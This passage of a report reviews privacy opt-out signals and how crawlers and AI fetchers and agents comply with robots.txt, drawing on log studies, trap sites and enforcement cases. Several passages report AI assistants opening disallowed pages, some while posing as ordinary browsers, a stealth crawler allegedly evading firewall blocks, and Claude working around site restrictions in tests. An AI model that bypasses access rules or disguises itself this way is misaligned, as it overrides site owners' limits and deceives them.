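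California's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, also enforces the Act, and it announced several cases in November 2026. CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026) alleges that Hertz failed to process opt-out signals and made opting out needlessly difficult. Hertz must pay the fine, test every quarter whether opt-outs work across browsers and devices, and publish how many opt-outs arrived as signals. *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement* (De La Torre, 2026) describes a case in which the vehicle maker Polaris pays $910,986, partly for ignoring browser signals. CalPrivacy's investigators also saw that clicking "Decline All" on Polaris's site triggered a tracking pixel, a tiny image that sends another company, in this case Meta, a record of the visit.

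Other penalties under the Act have been larger, but not all of them were for ignoring a signal. General Motors' $12.75 million penalty, for instance, concerned data from connected vehicles.

From January 2027, the California Opt Me Out Act will require browsers to offer a setting for the signal, which will make it easy for more people to send. On December 4, 2026, CalPrivacy (2026) proposed rules that would name GPC and require businesses to honor a signal before they load the trackers the user has refused. The agency is taking comments until January 20, 2027. The browser mandate may affect the inequality in both directions. It makes failures easier for ordinary users to notice, but if many more visitors opt out, a site stands to lose more revenue by obeying.

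### How many sites obey

Legal force has not brought anything like full compliance. Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, sent the signal to 11,708 sites and checked whether each site relayed the refusal through "privacy strings", short codes that carry a visitor's choice to advertising companies. A site passed the test if every string it used switched to "opted out". Of the sites they could assess, 44% passed in December 2023, 43% in February 2024 and 45% in April.

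These percentages cover only the sites that used at least one of the four strings the researchers could read, about a third of those that appeared to sell or share personal data. The rest may have honored the signal in some other way, or not at all.

More recent figures are similar. *One String to Rule Them All* (Aziz and Wilson, 2026) reports a crawl of 7,896 popular websites from California addresses in late 2025. On receiving GPC, 46.6% of the 1,310 sites that used the advertising industry's older string set it to "opted out", and 47.2% of the 1,092 sites that used the newer string did the same. An earlier study had found only 15% for the newer string in April 2024, so compliance there has improved. Kochar and colleagues describe overall compliance as rising steadily but slowly. The figures for the older string don't show a steady rise, since previous studies of different samples found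 12.5%, 38% and 50%.

Even a correct string may not change much. In Aziz and Wilson's baseline crawl, 82.7% of advertising companies never received either string from any of the sites that supported them. Whichever opt-out method was used, only 5% to 7% of sites stopped loading tracking pixels altogether, and 29% to 38% loaded at least as many as before. Some of these sites may still have complied with the law, because some recipients may have been service providers under private contracts that the researchers couldn't see.

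Sites' own statements are also unreliable. In *PrivAudit* (2026), an audit that included 1,000 popular sites, 43.6% of the sites that claimed not to sell data set other companies' targeting cookies on a first visit.

A rough calculation shows why so many companies might take the risk. In April 2024, 1,946 of the sites that Hausladen and colleagues could assess failed their test. Suppose regulators chose ten of those sites at random each year and fined them $1.5 million each. A site's yearly chance of a fine would be about 0.5%, and its expected loss about $7,700. A popular site could easily earn more than that from targeted advertising. The risk is greater for a well-known company, because regulators don't choose at random, and legal fees and bad publicity add to the fine.

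The same calculation suggests how enforcement could change. Researchers can already send the signal to thousands of sites and record the response, so detection is technically easy, but far fewer violations lead to a penalty. Hausladen and colleagues recommend concentrating on big publishers, which tend to use the same privacy strings on all their sites, so one correction fixes many sites. Regulators can also take away the gain from ignoring the signal. CalPrivacy ordered the clothing retailer Filson to stop all device-based sales and sharing of Californians' data with advertising companies until it can certify compliance. For a company that could not afford a multimillion-dollar fine, that order may matter more than the $217,987 it has to pay.

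### How far the comparison goes

*SoK* comes close to attributing Do Not Track's failure and GPC's success to the fact that only GPC had a law behind it. The two signals are the best pair available for this comparison, since both are simple settings that a browser sends to every site. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of penalties, because the law also defined what a site had to stop doing and named authorities who could settle disputes about it. If the W3C had agreed on a definition of tracking in 2012, more companies might have honored Do Not Track without any threat of fines, though there is no way to test this.

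The other cases, P3P and ACAP, differ in still more ways. P3P required sites to write complicated files, and ACAP set publishers against search engines over commercial terms. With so few signals to compare, no one can separate the effect of legal backing from the effects of simplicity, clear definitions and the parties' bargaining power. The compliance figures don't isolate the effect of legal backing either. An earlier study found that 12% of sites respected GPC in August 2022, the month of the Sephora settlement, and Hausladen and colleagues describe their figure of about 44% as a substantial increase. An increase would be consistent with enforcement working, but the earlier study selected its sites differently.

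Enforcement also depends on who has to obey. Privacy regulators pursue companies with well-known names and fixed web addresses, whose sites they can test at any time. With agents, the shop has the fixed address, and the party that should obey comes and goes, perhaps through a customer's home connection. A legal duty could work fairly well against a large operator such as OpenAI or Google and still have little effect on someone running a modified agent at home.

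Agents also make it harder to send a preference. Kochar and colleagues point out that a browser gives users a single place to attach a preference to every outgoing request. An assistant that books a trip may instead hand the task to a travel agent's software, which passes the traveler's name and dates to the hotel's software. The user normally knows only about the assistant, and a preference given to it reaches the hotel only if each program passes it on. Many GPC refusals already get lost on the much shorter route from a website to its advertisers.

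### A file that spread without a law

The advertising industry's ads.txt suggests that a signal can work without legal force if the incentives are right. Sites use this public file to list the companies authorized to sell their advertising space. Aziz and Wilson requested the file from 7,727 popular sites and received a valid one from 2,412, or 31.2%. That is a large share for a voluntary format, especially since sites without advertising have no use for it.

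The inequality offers a plausible explanation. Suppose a dishonest company offers an advertiser space on a newspaper's site that it has no right to sell. The advertiser's software can check the newspaper's ads.txt, find that the seller isn't listed, and decline to buy. The newspaper has a reason to publish the file because the fraud diverts money from it, and the advertiser has a reason to check it to avoid paying for space it won't get. If most buyers check, the dishonest seller has little to gain by ignoring the list, so nobody needs to catch and punish it afterwards.

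The check works because it comes before payment and because the party that makes it would bear the loss. Robots.txt has no such check, since the server sends the page whether or not the visitor has read the file. A shop that accepts orders from agents, however, can refuse an order before shipping anything. It could reject agents that don't identify themselves, or orders that exceed a published limit. It still couldn't enforce a rule that the agent must ask its user first, unless the order came with evidence that the user had agreed.

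## What server logs and trap sites show about crawlers, 2007 to 2025

Because robots.txt involves no check before the server sends a page, an owner can find out only afterwards, from the server's log, whether a visitor obeyed it. If LampFinder, the crawler from the earlier example, read the shop's file and then opened a closed page anyway, the log would contain two lines like these:

```
203.0.113.7 [03/Mar/2025:09:14:02] "GET /robots.txt" 200 "LampFinder/1.0"
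203.0.113.7 [03/Mar/2025:09:14:05] "GET /account/orders" 200 "LampFinder/1.0"
```

Each line of a server log records the visitor's network address, the time, the path requested, the server's reply (200 means it sent the page) and the user-agent string. Only the user-agent string contains the crawler's name, and the visitor supplies that string.

Researchers study server logs either from ordinary traffic on working sites or from trap sites, also called honeypots, which exist only to attract crawlers. Duke University's *Duke Students Set Digital Traps* (2025) describes a student honeypot project that uses fake pages to learn how and when AI bots collect data.

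### The Penn State studies

The first large study, *A Large-Scale Study of Robots.txt* (Sun, Zhuang and Giles, 2007), examined the files rather than the crawlers. It checked 7,593 websites of universities, governments, newspapers and large companies five times between December 2005 and October 2006. The share with a robots.txt file rose from 35% to 38.5%. Newspapers (46%) and American universities (45.9%) used it most, and Asian universities least (15.4%). Almost 94% of the files had a group of rules for all robots, and most of the 1,056 robots named in the files appeared only once or twice.

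Many site owners made mistakes in their robots.txt files. Sun and colleagues found 282 files with ambiguous rules, 18 with contradictory ones and 13 with the wrong file name. They also noticed that the crawlers of Google, Yahoo and MSN kept copies of the file and so might break a newly added rule. A few disallowed links did appear in those search engines. The study has no other evidence on whether crawlers obeyed the rules.

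For *Measuring the Web Crawler Ethics* (2010), Giles, Sun and Isaac Councill built a honeypot and scored each crawler by the rules it violated. Most commercial crawlers mostly complied, but some consistently broke or misread the same rules. A crawler that breaks the same rule every time probably has a bug or follows a deliberate policy. A site owner can complain to the operator about either if the crawler uses its real name.

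### Four files on one Duke University site

*Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed log study of the AI period. It covers 3.9 million requests to 36 websites over 40 days in early 2025, excluding traffic from logged-in users and the university's wireless network. The twenty most active identified bots accounted for more than 40% of the requests. Two of those, the Chinese search crawler YisouSpider and Apple's Applebot, made up 30%.

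For the experiment, the team chose one site that attracted many bots and gave it four versions of robots.txt, each for two weeks. The first, used in January 2025, was the site's usual file, which disallowed only an error page, a test page and a secure directory. The second added a "Crawl-delay" line of 30 seconds. The third disallowed everything except the /page-data/ directory, and the fourth disallowed the whole site. At the university's request, the last two files exempted eight crawlers, including Googlebot and Bingbot, so the experiment can't show whether the largest search engines would have obeyed a ban.

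Kim and colleagues calculated a compliance ratio between 0 and 1 for each bot, and the calculation depended on the rule:

- For the crawl delay, they grouped requests that shared a network, an address and a user-agent string, and took the share of gaps that lasted at least 30 seconds. If a bot sent requests at 0, 10, 50, 90 and 100 seconds, two of its four gaps would be long enough, and it would score 0.5. A visitor that sent only one request scored 1.
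- For the limited access, they took the share of a bot's requests that went to /page-data/ or to robots.txt.
- For the full ban, they took the share that went to robots.txt, the only file still open.

The researchers compared each bot's score with its score in January, because a slow crawler would pass the delay test without having read the rule. They then averaged the scores by category, giving more weight to bots that sent more requests.

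| | 30-second delay | One directory open | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bots | 0.618 | 0.314 | 0.261 |
| AI assistants | 0.910 | 0.131 | 1.000 |
| AI data scrapers | 0.560 | 0.352 | 0.771 |
| SEO crawlers | 0.645 | 0.832 | 0.639 |
| Headless browsers | 0.036 | 0.278 | 0.011 |

"AI assistants" here are programs such as ChatGPT-User that fetch pages in response to a user's request, and "AI data scrapers" are crawlers that collect training material. SEO crawlers gather data for companies that help sites rank higher in search results. Headless browsers are browsers that a program controls without a visible window, and most of those in the study were probably scrapers that didn't identify themselves by a known name.

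Kim and colleagues conclude from the top row that bots are less likely to comply with stricter rules. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because some of the three tests are easier to pass by accident than others. Many bots already waited 30 seconds between requests in January, but almost no bot requests only robots.txt unless told to stay out. The two AI categories in the table also don't fit the pattern, because both scored highest under the full ban. The overall average fell because other kinds of bots scored so low.

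Individual crawlers differed even more than the categories. GPTBot and ClaudeBot both scored 1.000 under the ban, so nobody using either name requested anything except robots.txt during those two weeks. Applebot scored 0.043, although Apple promises to respect the file. It made about 22 requests for closed pages for every request for robots.txt. The crawler of BrightEdge, a marketing software company, also had low scores despite a similar promise.

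### What the Duke ratio leaves out

The average of 0.261 is weighted by requests, and crawlers that obey a ban send few of them, so it doesn't mean that about a quarter of the bots obeyed. Suppose nine crawlers each read robots.txt once a day for two weeks and request nothing else, while a tenth reads it just as often but also fetches 5,000 pages that the file bans. Nine out of ten have obeyed, but they sent only 126 requests between them and the tenth sent 5,014, so the weighted average is 0.03. Kim and colleagues also dropped bots that sent fewer than five requests under any version of the file, so a crawler that read the ban once and never came back isn't counted.

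The ratio can also differ between crawlers that did the same harm. If two crawlers each take 100 disallowed pages, one that reads robots.txt 100 times scores 0.5 and one that reads it once scores 0.01. Counting requests for disallowed pages avoids this problem. TollBit, whose 2026 figures on AI fetchers are reported by PPC Land, treats any request to a disallowed address as a bypass.

The four files ran one after another, so anything else that changed between January and March could look like a response to the rules. For example, activity from YisouSpider, one of the two busiest bots, jumped in mid-March, and a jump like that can move a weighted average on its own. A better design would have run the four files at the same time on similar sites, or switched between them at random. The data also came from only one site, chosen because bots already visited it heavily, so it is hard to know how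 far the figures apply to a small shop.

Nine of the 34 bots in the crawl-delay analysis never requested robots.txt, and neither did 15 of the 47 in each of the other two analyses. A few of these, including Slack's link-preview bot, still had fairly good compliance scores. They may have behaved that way all along, or they may have used a copy of the file fetched earlier. Kim and colleagues could not tell which. Bytespider, the crawler of TikTok's owner ByteDance, requested the file while some versions were in place but not others.

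Spoofing distorts the scores in both directions. If a scraper calls itself Applebot and takes a thousand closed pages, Apple's score falls for something Apple didn't do. If it calls itself Googlebot, the violation usually goes uncounted, because robots.txt allowed Googlebot almost everywhere. Kim and colleagues regard this as a serious weakness of robots.txt, since sites that want to exclude scrapers usually still want to admit search engines. They recorded the network behind each request, which helps to expose impostors. A "Googlebot" request from a small hosting company is suspicious but not proof of spoofing, because crawler operators also rent servers. GPTBot's perfect score is more informative than Applebot's poor one, which impostors could have caused. They couldn't have raised GPTBot's score to 1.000 if the real crawler had taken closed pages.

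### Two sites closed from the start

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, ran a cleaner but much smaller test. They built two websites with simple text and images, and both sites' robots.txt files disallowed AI crawlers from the beginning. One file banned every robot with the asterisk group, and the other listed each AI crawler by name. The team linked to the sites from their own pages, monitored visits from September 2024 to March 2025, and identified visitors by IP address and user-agent string. For operators that don't publish their addresses, they checked whether other people had seen the same crawler on the same network.

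Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted. Seven obeyed robots.txt: Amazonbot, Applebot, ClaudeBot, GPTBot, OpenAI's search crawler OAI-SearchBot, Meta-ExternalAgent, and Common Crawl's CCBot. Bytespider read the file and ignored it, but its operator, ByteDance, had not promised to comply. OpenAI had said that ChatGPT-User would respect robots.txt, but it visited once without requesting the file, from an address confirmed to be OpenAI's. The team had not asked ChatGPT to visit and could not explain why it did. Every other crawler whose operator had promised to comply did so.

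This is good evidence about a handful of large companies but little evidence about others, because most of the AI crawlers on the team's list never visited the two test sites. The absent crawlers included PerplexityBot and several more whose operators promise compliance. The sites also contained nothing valuable. A crawler gives up less by staying away from an obscure test page than by staying away from a newspaper, so the test was easy to pass.

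Liu and colleagues then tested user-triggered fetchers by asking AI assistants to open the team's sites. The built-in fetchers of ChatGPT and Meta's assistant read robots.txt and obeyed it. The team also tried the 5,000 most popular apps that outside developers had built for ChatGPT's store, and found 23 separate outside crawlers that could fetch a page. Only one read robots.txt and obeyed it. Another requested the file incorrectly because of a bug, a third usually didn't request it, and the remaining 20 never did.

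Requests from those apps come from a different company's server, so OpenAI's promise doesn't cover them, though a user might reasonably assume it does. The site's owner may never have heard of that company. In terms of the inequality, a small developer has little reputation to lose, and few owners will trace the visit back to it.

### Memorized sentences and one closed directory

Cui, Zha and colleagues looked for violations on a much larger scale in *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*. They downloaded 582,281 robots.txt files from popular domains in April 2024, of which 42,930 (about 7%) named at least one of 18 bots connected with language models. They then asked whether models had memorized text from sites that ban those bots.

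The test works because a language model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data. The team collected 2,622 distinctive sentences from sites such as nj.com, pennlive.com and Vogue's British edition, all of which disallowed the bots in question. They used Google to check that each sentence appeared almost nowhere else. Then they gave a model the sentence before it, asked for the next one, and measured how closely the answer matched the original. They counted a score of at least 0.83 out of 1 as a sign of memorization.

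Cui and colleagues report 382 such cases for four closed models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Cohere, although their figures for the individual models add up to 305. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro had the most, with 112 matches out of 1,796 sentences, or about 6%. Three open models produced another 83.

One problem with treating these matches as violations of robots.txt is that the test for closed models might produce false positives. Its prompt listed the words that the answer had to contain, taken from the real next sentence, so a capable model might put them in nearly the right order without ever having seen the article. Cui and colleagues found no false positives when they validated their approach on a model with known training data, but they tested the version for open models, which steers the model's word choices directly and doesn't use this prompt.

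The second problem is that the articles may have been collected before their owners could ban the crawler. The sentences for the closed models date from before May 10, 2023, and OpenAI didn't announce GPTBot until that August, so no owner could have banned it by name before then. A crawler may have followed the rules of the day when it collected the articles. A later ban doesn't remove them from training data, a limit listed as "No Take-Backs" in the slides for a talk on Liu and colleagues' study, *Somesite I Used to Crawl*.

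The text may also have come from another source, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge. A publisher may have licensed it, or a data broker may have sold it. In 1,583 cases, a site barred GPTBot completely but gave full access to CCBot, whose archive many AI developers use. An operator could train on such a site's pages without its own crawler breaking a rule.

Site owners' own robots.txt files cause part of this gap, because a crawler can comply with them fully and still do what the owner didn't want. Cui and colleagues found 98 sites whose written policies prohibited AI training. Only 43 of them fully disallowed GPTBot, while 18 allowed every bot on the list. The owners of another 74 sites, including weather.com, tried to block crawlers with "Disallow: *" where the standard requires "Disallow: /", and common software reads the mistaken line as permission. Many owners don't know the convention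 exists. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt.

Cui and colleagues have stronger evidence about ChatGPT-User. They set up a web server and used robots.txt to close one directory to this fetcher, leaving the rest open. On March 28, 2025, they asked ChatGPT to summarize a page in the closed directory. The server's log shows that ChatGPT-User requested robots.txt and then the forbidden page within the same second. At the time, OpenAI told site owners in its documentation that they could use robots.txt to keep ChatGPT-User out. This is only one request, but it is hard to explain away because the fetcher had just downloaded the rule it broke.

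Cui and colleagues also tried to detect visits to other people's sites, whose logs they couldn't see. They wrote 20 questions about each of five sites that disallowed ChatGPT-User, asking for facts such as current prices and film rankings. ChatGPT answered between 36% and 60% correctly, which they treat as proof that it had read the pages. It might have found the answers in a search index or on another site, so these results are much weaker evidence than the log.

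### Why the studies disagree

The findings conflict most on Applebot, which obeyed a complete ban on Liu and colleagues' sites but scored 0.043 under one at Duke. Spoofing could explain some of the difference, because the Duke study identified visitors by the names they gave. A simpler explanation is that, according to Apple's documentation, Applebot follows the rules for Googlebot when a robots.txt file mentions Googlebot but not Applebot. The Duke file allowed Googlebot almost everything and didn't mention Applebot. The Googlebot rules couldn't have applied on Liu and colleagues' sites, because one of their two files named Applebot and the other had only the asterisk group.

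If this is the reason, Applebot's behavior at Duke matched what Apple had promised but still violated RFC 9309, which requires a crawler without its own group to follow the asterisk group. A site owner who knew only the standard could not have predicted this. This explanation would also mean that a crawler with a score near zero doesn't necessarily ignore robots.txt.

The results for ChatGPT-User look chaotic at first:

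| Study | What robots.txt closed | What ChatGPT-User did |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, requested visits | The whole site | Read the file and stayed out |
| Liu and colleagues, unprompted visit | The whole site | Visited without reading the file |
| Kim and colleagues | All but one directory | Scored 0.131 |
| Kim and colleagues | The whole site | Requested only robots.txt |
| Cui and colleagues | One directory | Read the file and opened a closed page |

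Apart from the single unprompted visit, the fetcher obeyed complete bans and ignored partial ones. Its software may have checked only whether the whole site was closed, without comparing each path with the rules. A change of policy at OpenAI is a less likely explanation, because the last three rows all come from the same few months of early 2025. Nobody has directly tested whether the software works this way, though it would be easy to do with one server and several versions of the file. The lamp shop wants to close its checkout and keep its catalogue open, and a fetcher that checks only for complete bans would ignore that rule.

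The two studies also covered different programs. Liu and colleagues' main result covers nine AI crawlers, nearly all from large companies with a reputation to protect. Kim and colleagues included every bot they could identify, from GPTBot to generic programming tools that anyone can run, so their average compliance will be lower even if each crawler behaves identically in both studies. Liu and colleagues also had their ban in place before the first crawler arrived, whereas Kim and colleagues' ban at Duke replaced more permissive files, so a crawler using an old copy could break it before fetching the new file.

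The studies even disagree about which operators promised to respect robots.txt. Kim and colleagues list PerplexityBot among the bots whose operators say they won't, while the other two teams list it among those whose operators say they will. Cui and colleagues explain that Perplexity has two programs and disclaims compliance only for Perplexity-User, which fetches pages at a user's request. A finding such as "every crawler that promised compliance complied" therefore depends on whether the researchers read the correct page of each company's documentation.

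### Visitors without a name

All of these studies work best for crawlers that announce themselves. The Duke logs contained thousands of different user-agent strings, and only a handful belonged to bots the team could identify. The rest could have come from people, scrapers posing as people, or both.

*AI web scrapers* (2025), a blog post by the owner of a small site, describes the site's traffic after the owner added a robots.txt file that disallowed Scrapy, a free scraping tool, and a few other common crawlers. In a 15-hour period the next day, the site received 146,434 requests, including 34,123 from Scrapy. Another 26,825 came from visitors claiming to be versions of the Safari browser, with random-looking build numbers and stray text. Amazonbot, ClaudeBot and GPTBot together sent about 14,000, roughly a tenth of the total.

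The owner concluded that many bots read the new file, scrambled their names and kept crawling. That's plausible, but two days of data from one site can't establish it, since a different scraper might have arrived by coincidence. If the owner is right, log studies have a bias that gets worse as more sites publish bans. Suppose half the people running Scrapy responded to a ban by switching to a fake browser name. A researcher who grouped requests by user-agent string would see Scrapy's traffic fall by half and might report that the ban had partly worked, even though scrapers were still copying just as many pages.

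A trap site helps detect crawlers that pose as browsers. People have little reason to visit it, so a request that appears to come from Safari is suspicious. Researchers can count such requests as likely breaches but usually can't tell who sent them. Cryptographic signatures would let a site confirm the identity of crawlers that sign their requests, but operators who want to stay anonymous would not sign theirs.

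Logs also can't show what an operator does with a page after collecting it. Liu and colleagues point out that a site owner can't verify or enforce a promise that pages collected for AI search will stay out of training. Meta's crawler names didn't even distinguish training from user requests. Its documentation lists Meta-ExternalFetcher for pages that users ask for, but the team never saw that name. When they requested pages through Meta's assistant, the requests arrived under names that Meta also used when collecting training data.

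The Duke site's owner could conclude from GPTBot's perfect score that OpenAI's training crawler took no pages under its own name during those two weeks. The log could not show whether OpenAI already had the pages from an earlier visit or got them later from someone else's archive.

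## What deployed AI fetchers and agents do with robots.txt

GPTBot's perfect score at Duke is weak evidence of how ChatGPT behaves when someone asks it to open a page, because a different program, ChatGPT-User, makes those visits. Since December 2025, OpenAI has warned site owners that robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User. Google and Perplexity take a similar position on programs that act at a user's request, while Anthropic promises that its fetcher will obey the file.

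These promises matter when judging the evidence, because shops that believe a company will obey a robots.txt rule keep relying on it even if the company ignores it. A company that announces it will ignore the rule has at least warned shops to protect themselves in some other way.

### What the operators promise

Until December 9, 2025, OpenAI's page for site owners presented robots.txt as a control for its three main programs, GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User. That day the company limited this to GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, its search crawler, and added that the rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a user initiates the visit. The new wording reserves OpenAI's right to ignore the file without saying when it will, so an owner can't tell in advance whether a particular "Disallow" line will stop ChatGPT-User. PPC Land, which credits the marketing consultant Pieter Serraris with spotting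 the change, reads it more strongly, to mean that ChatGPT-User will ignore robots.txt.

The same wording was in place in August 2026, when Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* pointed out a problem for site owners who block every OpenAI program. OpenAI treats a ban on OAI-SearchBot as an opt-out from ChatGPT's search answers, so a site that bans both OAI-SearchBot and the fetcher gives up its place in those answers, while the fetcher may still open its pages.

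Google added Google-Agent to its list of user-triggered fetchers on March 20, 2026, and a later version of the list still included it. Google tells site owners that such fetchers "generally ignore robots.txt rules" because a user requested the visit. By contrast, PPC Land reports, Googlebot and similar crawlers always follow robots.txt on automatic crawls. Special-case crawlers such as AdsBot may or may not follow it, depending on agreements about particular products.

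Perplexity has the same policy for Perplexity-User, according to the company documentation quoted by Can AI See It, a catalogue of bots.

Anthropic takes the opposite view. It clarified its documentation on its three bots in February 2026, according to PPC Land, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Anthropic Updates Crawler Docs* covered the documentation. As of November 2026, Anthropic still promised that all three bots, including its fetcher, Claude-User, honor robots.txt. It also says its bots will not try to bypass CAPTCHAs on the sites they crawl.

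The promise doesn't cover Claude-Agent, the name of Anthropic's hosted browsers. These include the browsers in Claude Duet, which CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* describes as a personal agent that became available by waitlist in October 2026. A separate page explains how these browsers identify themselves. A rule that keeps Claude-User out of the lamp shop's checkout may not keep Claude-Agent out.

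The shop can at least recognize the agent. *Duet is a polite agent* (Loosemore, 2026) found that Duet's browser adds "claude-agent" to its user-agent string, and urged the makers of two rival agents, Meta's Muse and Instinct, to do something similar. But a company's policy for its bots doesn't determine what a model will do once it controls a browser. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that Claude had worked around site restrictions in tests and internal use.

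### Is an agent the user's browser?

The case for ignoring robots.txt rests on a comparison with ordinary browsing. According to No Hacks, a podcast site about websites and AI agents, Google reasons that Chrome fetches whatever address a person types, regardless of robots.txt. If that person may open a shop's page, it seems odd that they should need the shop's permission to have software open it. Google's list of user-triggered fetchers also includes Read Aloud, which turns pages into speech. Few people would want a rule meant for crawlers to stop someone from listening to a page.

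Site owners reply that this is automated traffic and that it has grown greatly. Cloudflare found that AI crawling triggered by users' actions increased more than fifteenfold during 2025. Fortune (2026) reports figures from the security company HUMAN showing that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year. That growth started from almost nothing. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* notes that these agents still accounted for a tiny percentage of the total, and that training crawlers made up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic.

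Owners also lose money when software reads a page in place of a person, who might have seen an advertisement or bought something else. Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds* reports that TollBit, which monitors bots for publishers and sells licenses to their content, counted 179 AI bot visits to European sites for every person who arrived from an AI app. The ratio covers other kinds of bot as well as fetchers, but it shows why publishers don't regard an assistant as just another browser.

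The browser comparison is most convincing when a user pastes in an address and asks for a summary. It is much less convincing when a user asks for the best desk lamp under forty dollars, because the assistant then chooses which twenty shops to visit.

The argument from scale also has a weakness. If a thousand customers each send an agent to look at one lamp, the shop receives about as many visits as if they had come themselves. A rate limit would deal with excessive load without turning those customers away. A robots.txt rule for ChatGPT-User applies to all of its requests, so it can't distinguish excessive traffic from ordinary visits, or a link the user pasted from one the assistant found. In July 2026 the advertising trade body IAB Australia published guidance on AI crawlers, which PPC Land summarizes as concluding that robots.txt is not a reliable control for live agents.

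### Twelve assistants and one closed page each

Search Engine World's *Do AI Assistants Actually Respect Your robots.txt* describes a test of the case most favorable to the browser argument. For each of twelve assistants, the testers created two pages on a small website, one that robots.txt allowed and one that it disallowed. Each was a canary page, meaning it contained a unique string that would reveal whether anyone had read it. They pasted both addresses into the assistant's chat, asked for a summary and the reference number on the page, and checked the server's log.

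Nobody could have guessed the addresses or followed a link to them, so any request for a page almost certainly came from the assistant that had received that page's address, even if the visitor used a false name. This avoids the biggest problem with the Duke study, which had to rely on the names that bots gave.

Three of the twelve assistants left the closed page alone:

| How the visitor identified itself | Left the closed page alone | Opened it |
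|---|---|---|
| By its own bot name | ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity | Mistral |
| As its company's software, but without the expected bot name | None | Gemini, Meta AI |
| As an ordinary browser or a generic program | None | Copilot, DeepSeek, ERNIE, Grok, Kimi, Qwen |

Microsoft's Copilot reached the page through Diffbot, an outside scraping company, which presented itself as Chrome on Linux. Grok sent requests from 17 IP addresses in France, Brazil, Mexico and elsewhere, all labeled as coming from browsers on a Mac. In an ordinary log, they would have looked like visits from several different people. Kimi used ten addresses, and some of its requests named a version of Windows that doesn't exist.

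Openly ignoring robots.txt does less damage than disguising a bot as a human visitor. An owner who objects to Mistral's visits can set the server to reject its bot name. To block Grok, the owner has to tell its requests apart from those of real Mac users, and a mistake could turn away a customer. Gemini's visit at least fits Google's stated policy on user requests. ChatGPT and Perplexity obeyed the rule, although both companies now reserve the right to ignore it.

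In this test, ChatGPT-User opened the allowed page and skipped the disallowed one on the same site, although the studies from early 2025 suggested that it checks only for complete bans. Either OpenAI has changed the software since then or the earlier explanation was wrong.

The test was small, with one site, one round and one closed page per assistant. If an assistant failed to open the closed page for some unrelated reason, the testers would have counted it as obedient. They are also inconsistent about the canary strings, saying first that every page an assistant fetched led to a correct reference number in the chat, and later that Perplexity fetched a page and told the user it couldn't. This doesn't undo the main result, because the log is better evidence than the chat answers. The test also shows that asking an assistant whether it visited a page is unreliable.

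Three out of twelve is also the share of assistants that obeyed, not the share of visits. The assistants have very different numbers of users, and ChatGPT, probably the most popular, is among the three.

### What TollBit counts as a bypass

TollBit has published much larger measurements from working sites. It makes money when publishers charge AI companies, so it benefits if they conclude that robots.txt isn't protecting them. This incentive doesn't make its data wrong, but it is a good reason to examine how TollBit counts.

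In the first half of 2026, TollBit analyzed identified AI bots across 3,906 publishers, 456 of them in Europe. Search Engine Journal reports that about 15% of identified AI page fetchers on the European sites reached disallowed addresses. ChatGPT-User, ByteDance's Bytespider and Youbot each reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites whose robots.txt files named them.

The 15% is hard to compare with TollBit's earlier figures. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* found that 13.26% of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, about four times an earlier level. Later figures in TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* were about 30% on average and 42% for ChatGPT-User. The 15% covers only page fetchers on European sites, and Search Engine Journal gives it as a share of fetchers, not of requests, so the drop from 30% doesn't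 necessarily mean that compliance improved. As with the Duke averages, the two shares can differ widely when a few bots send most of the requests.

The number of sites where a fetcher breaks a rule depends partly on how many sites have a rule against it. TollBit found that 9% of European sites disallow Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America. For Perplexity-User, the shares were 13% and 26%. Far more sites disallow ChatGPT-User, so it has more chances to break a rule. PPC Land points out that a low count for a newer fetcher may only mean that few site owners have heard of it. Outside publishing, there may be hardly any rules to break. Mehri and colleagues found that only 5 of 569 startup websites blocked any fetcher that acts on user requests.

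TollBit counts every request to a disallowed address, which is a sensible way to measure how often bots go against site owners' wishes. The count doesn't measure how often operators break their commitments, because it includes visits by ChatGPT-User after OpenAI had withdrawn its commitment, and visits by Bytespider, whose operator hadn't made one when Liu and colleagues tested it. A bypass rate for Claude-User would be more useful for judging whether operators keep their commitments, but Search Engine Journal's account doesn't include one.

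The European figure also shouldn't be applied to the whole web. According to Digiday, TollBit found that bots ignored robots.txt on the median European site nearly three times as often as on the median North American one. TollBit's cofounder Olivia Joslin suggested that AI companies might want text in more languages. Grzegorz Piechota, a media researcher, thought the mix of publishers among TollBit's customers might also explain the gap. Cloudflare and the security company DataDome didn't find the same regional gap in their own data, but they were measuring how heavily bots visit publishers, not whether bots obey robots.txt.

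### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

Some Cloudflare customers complained that Perplexity could still describe their pages even though they had disallowed both of its declared bots in robots.txt and blocked them with firewall rules. *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, by Corral, Singhal and colleagues, reports what Cloudflare found when it investigated in August 2025.

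Corral and colleagues bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed. They disallowed all crawling in robots.txt and added firewall rules blocking Perplexity's bots. When they asked Perplexity about the domains, its answers included details of their content. They reported that once the firewall stopped the declared bot, requests arrived from a program posing as Chrome on a Mac. It used addresses outside Perplexity's published range and switched between networks. They estimated that it sent 3 to 6 million requests a day across tens of thousands of domains, compared with 20 to 25 million from Perplexity's declared fetcher.

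Perplexity publicly rejected the accusation, saying Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from BrowserBase, a service that rents out automated browsers, for Perplexity's own. It also argued that fetching pages for a user is different from crawling. Google makes a similar distinction.

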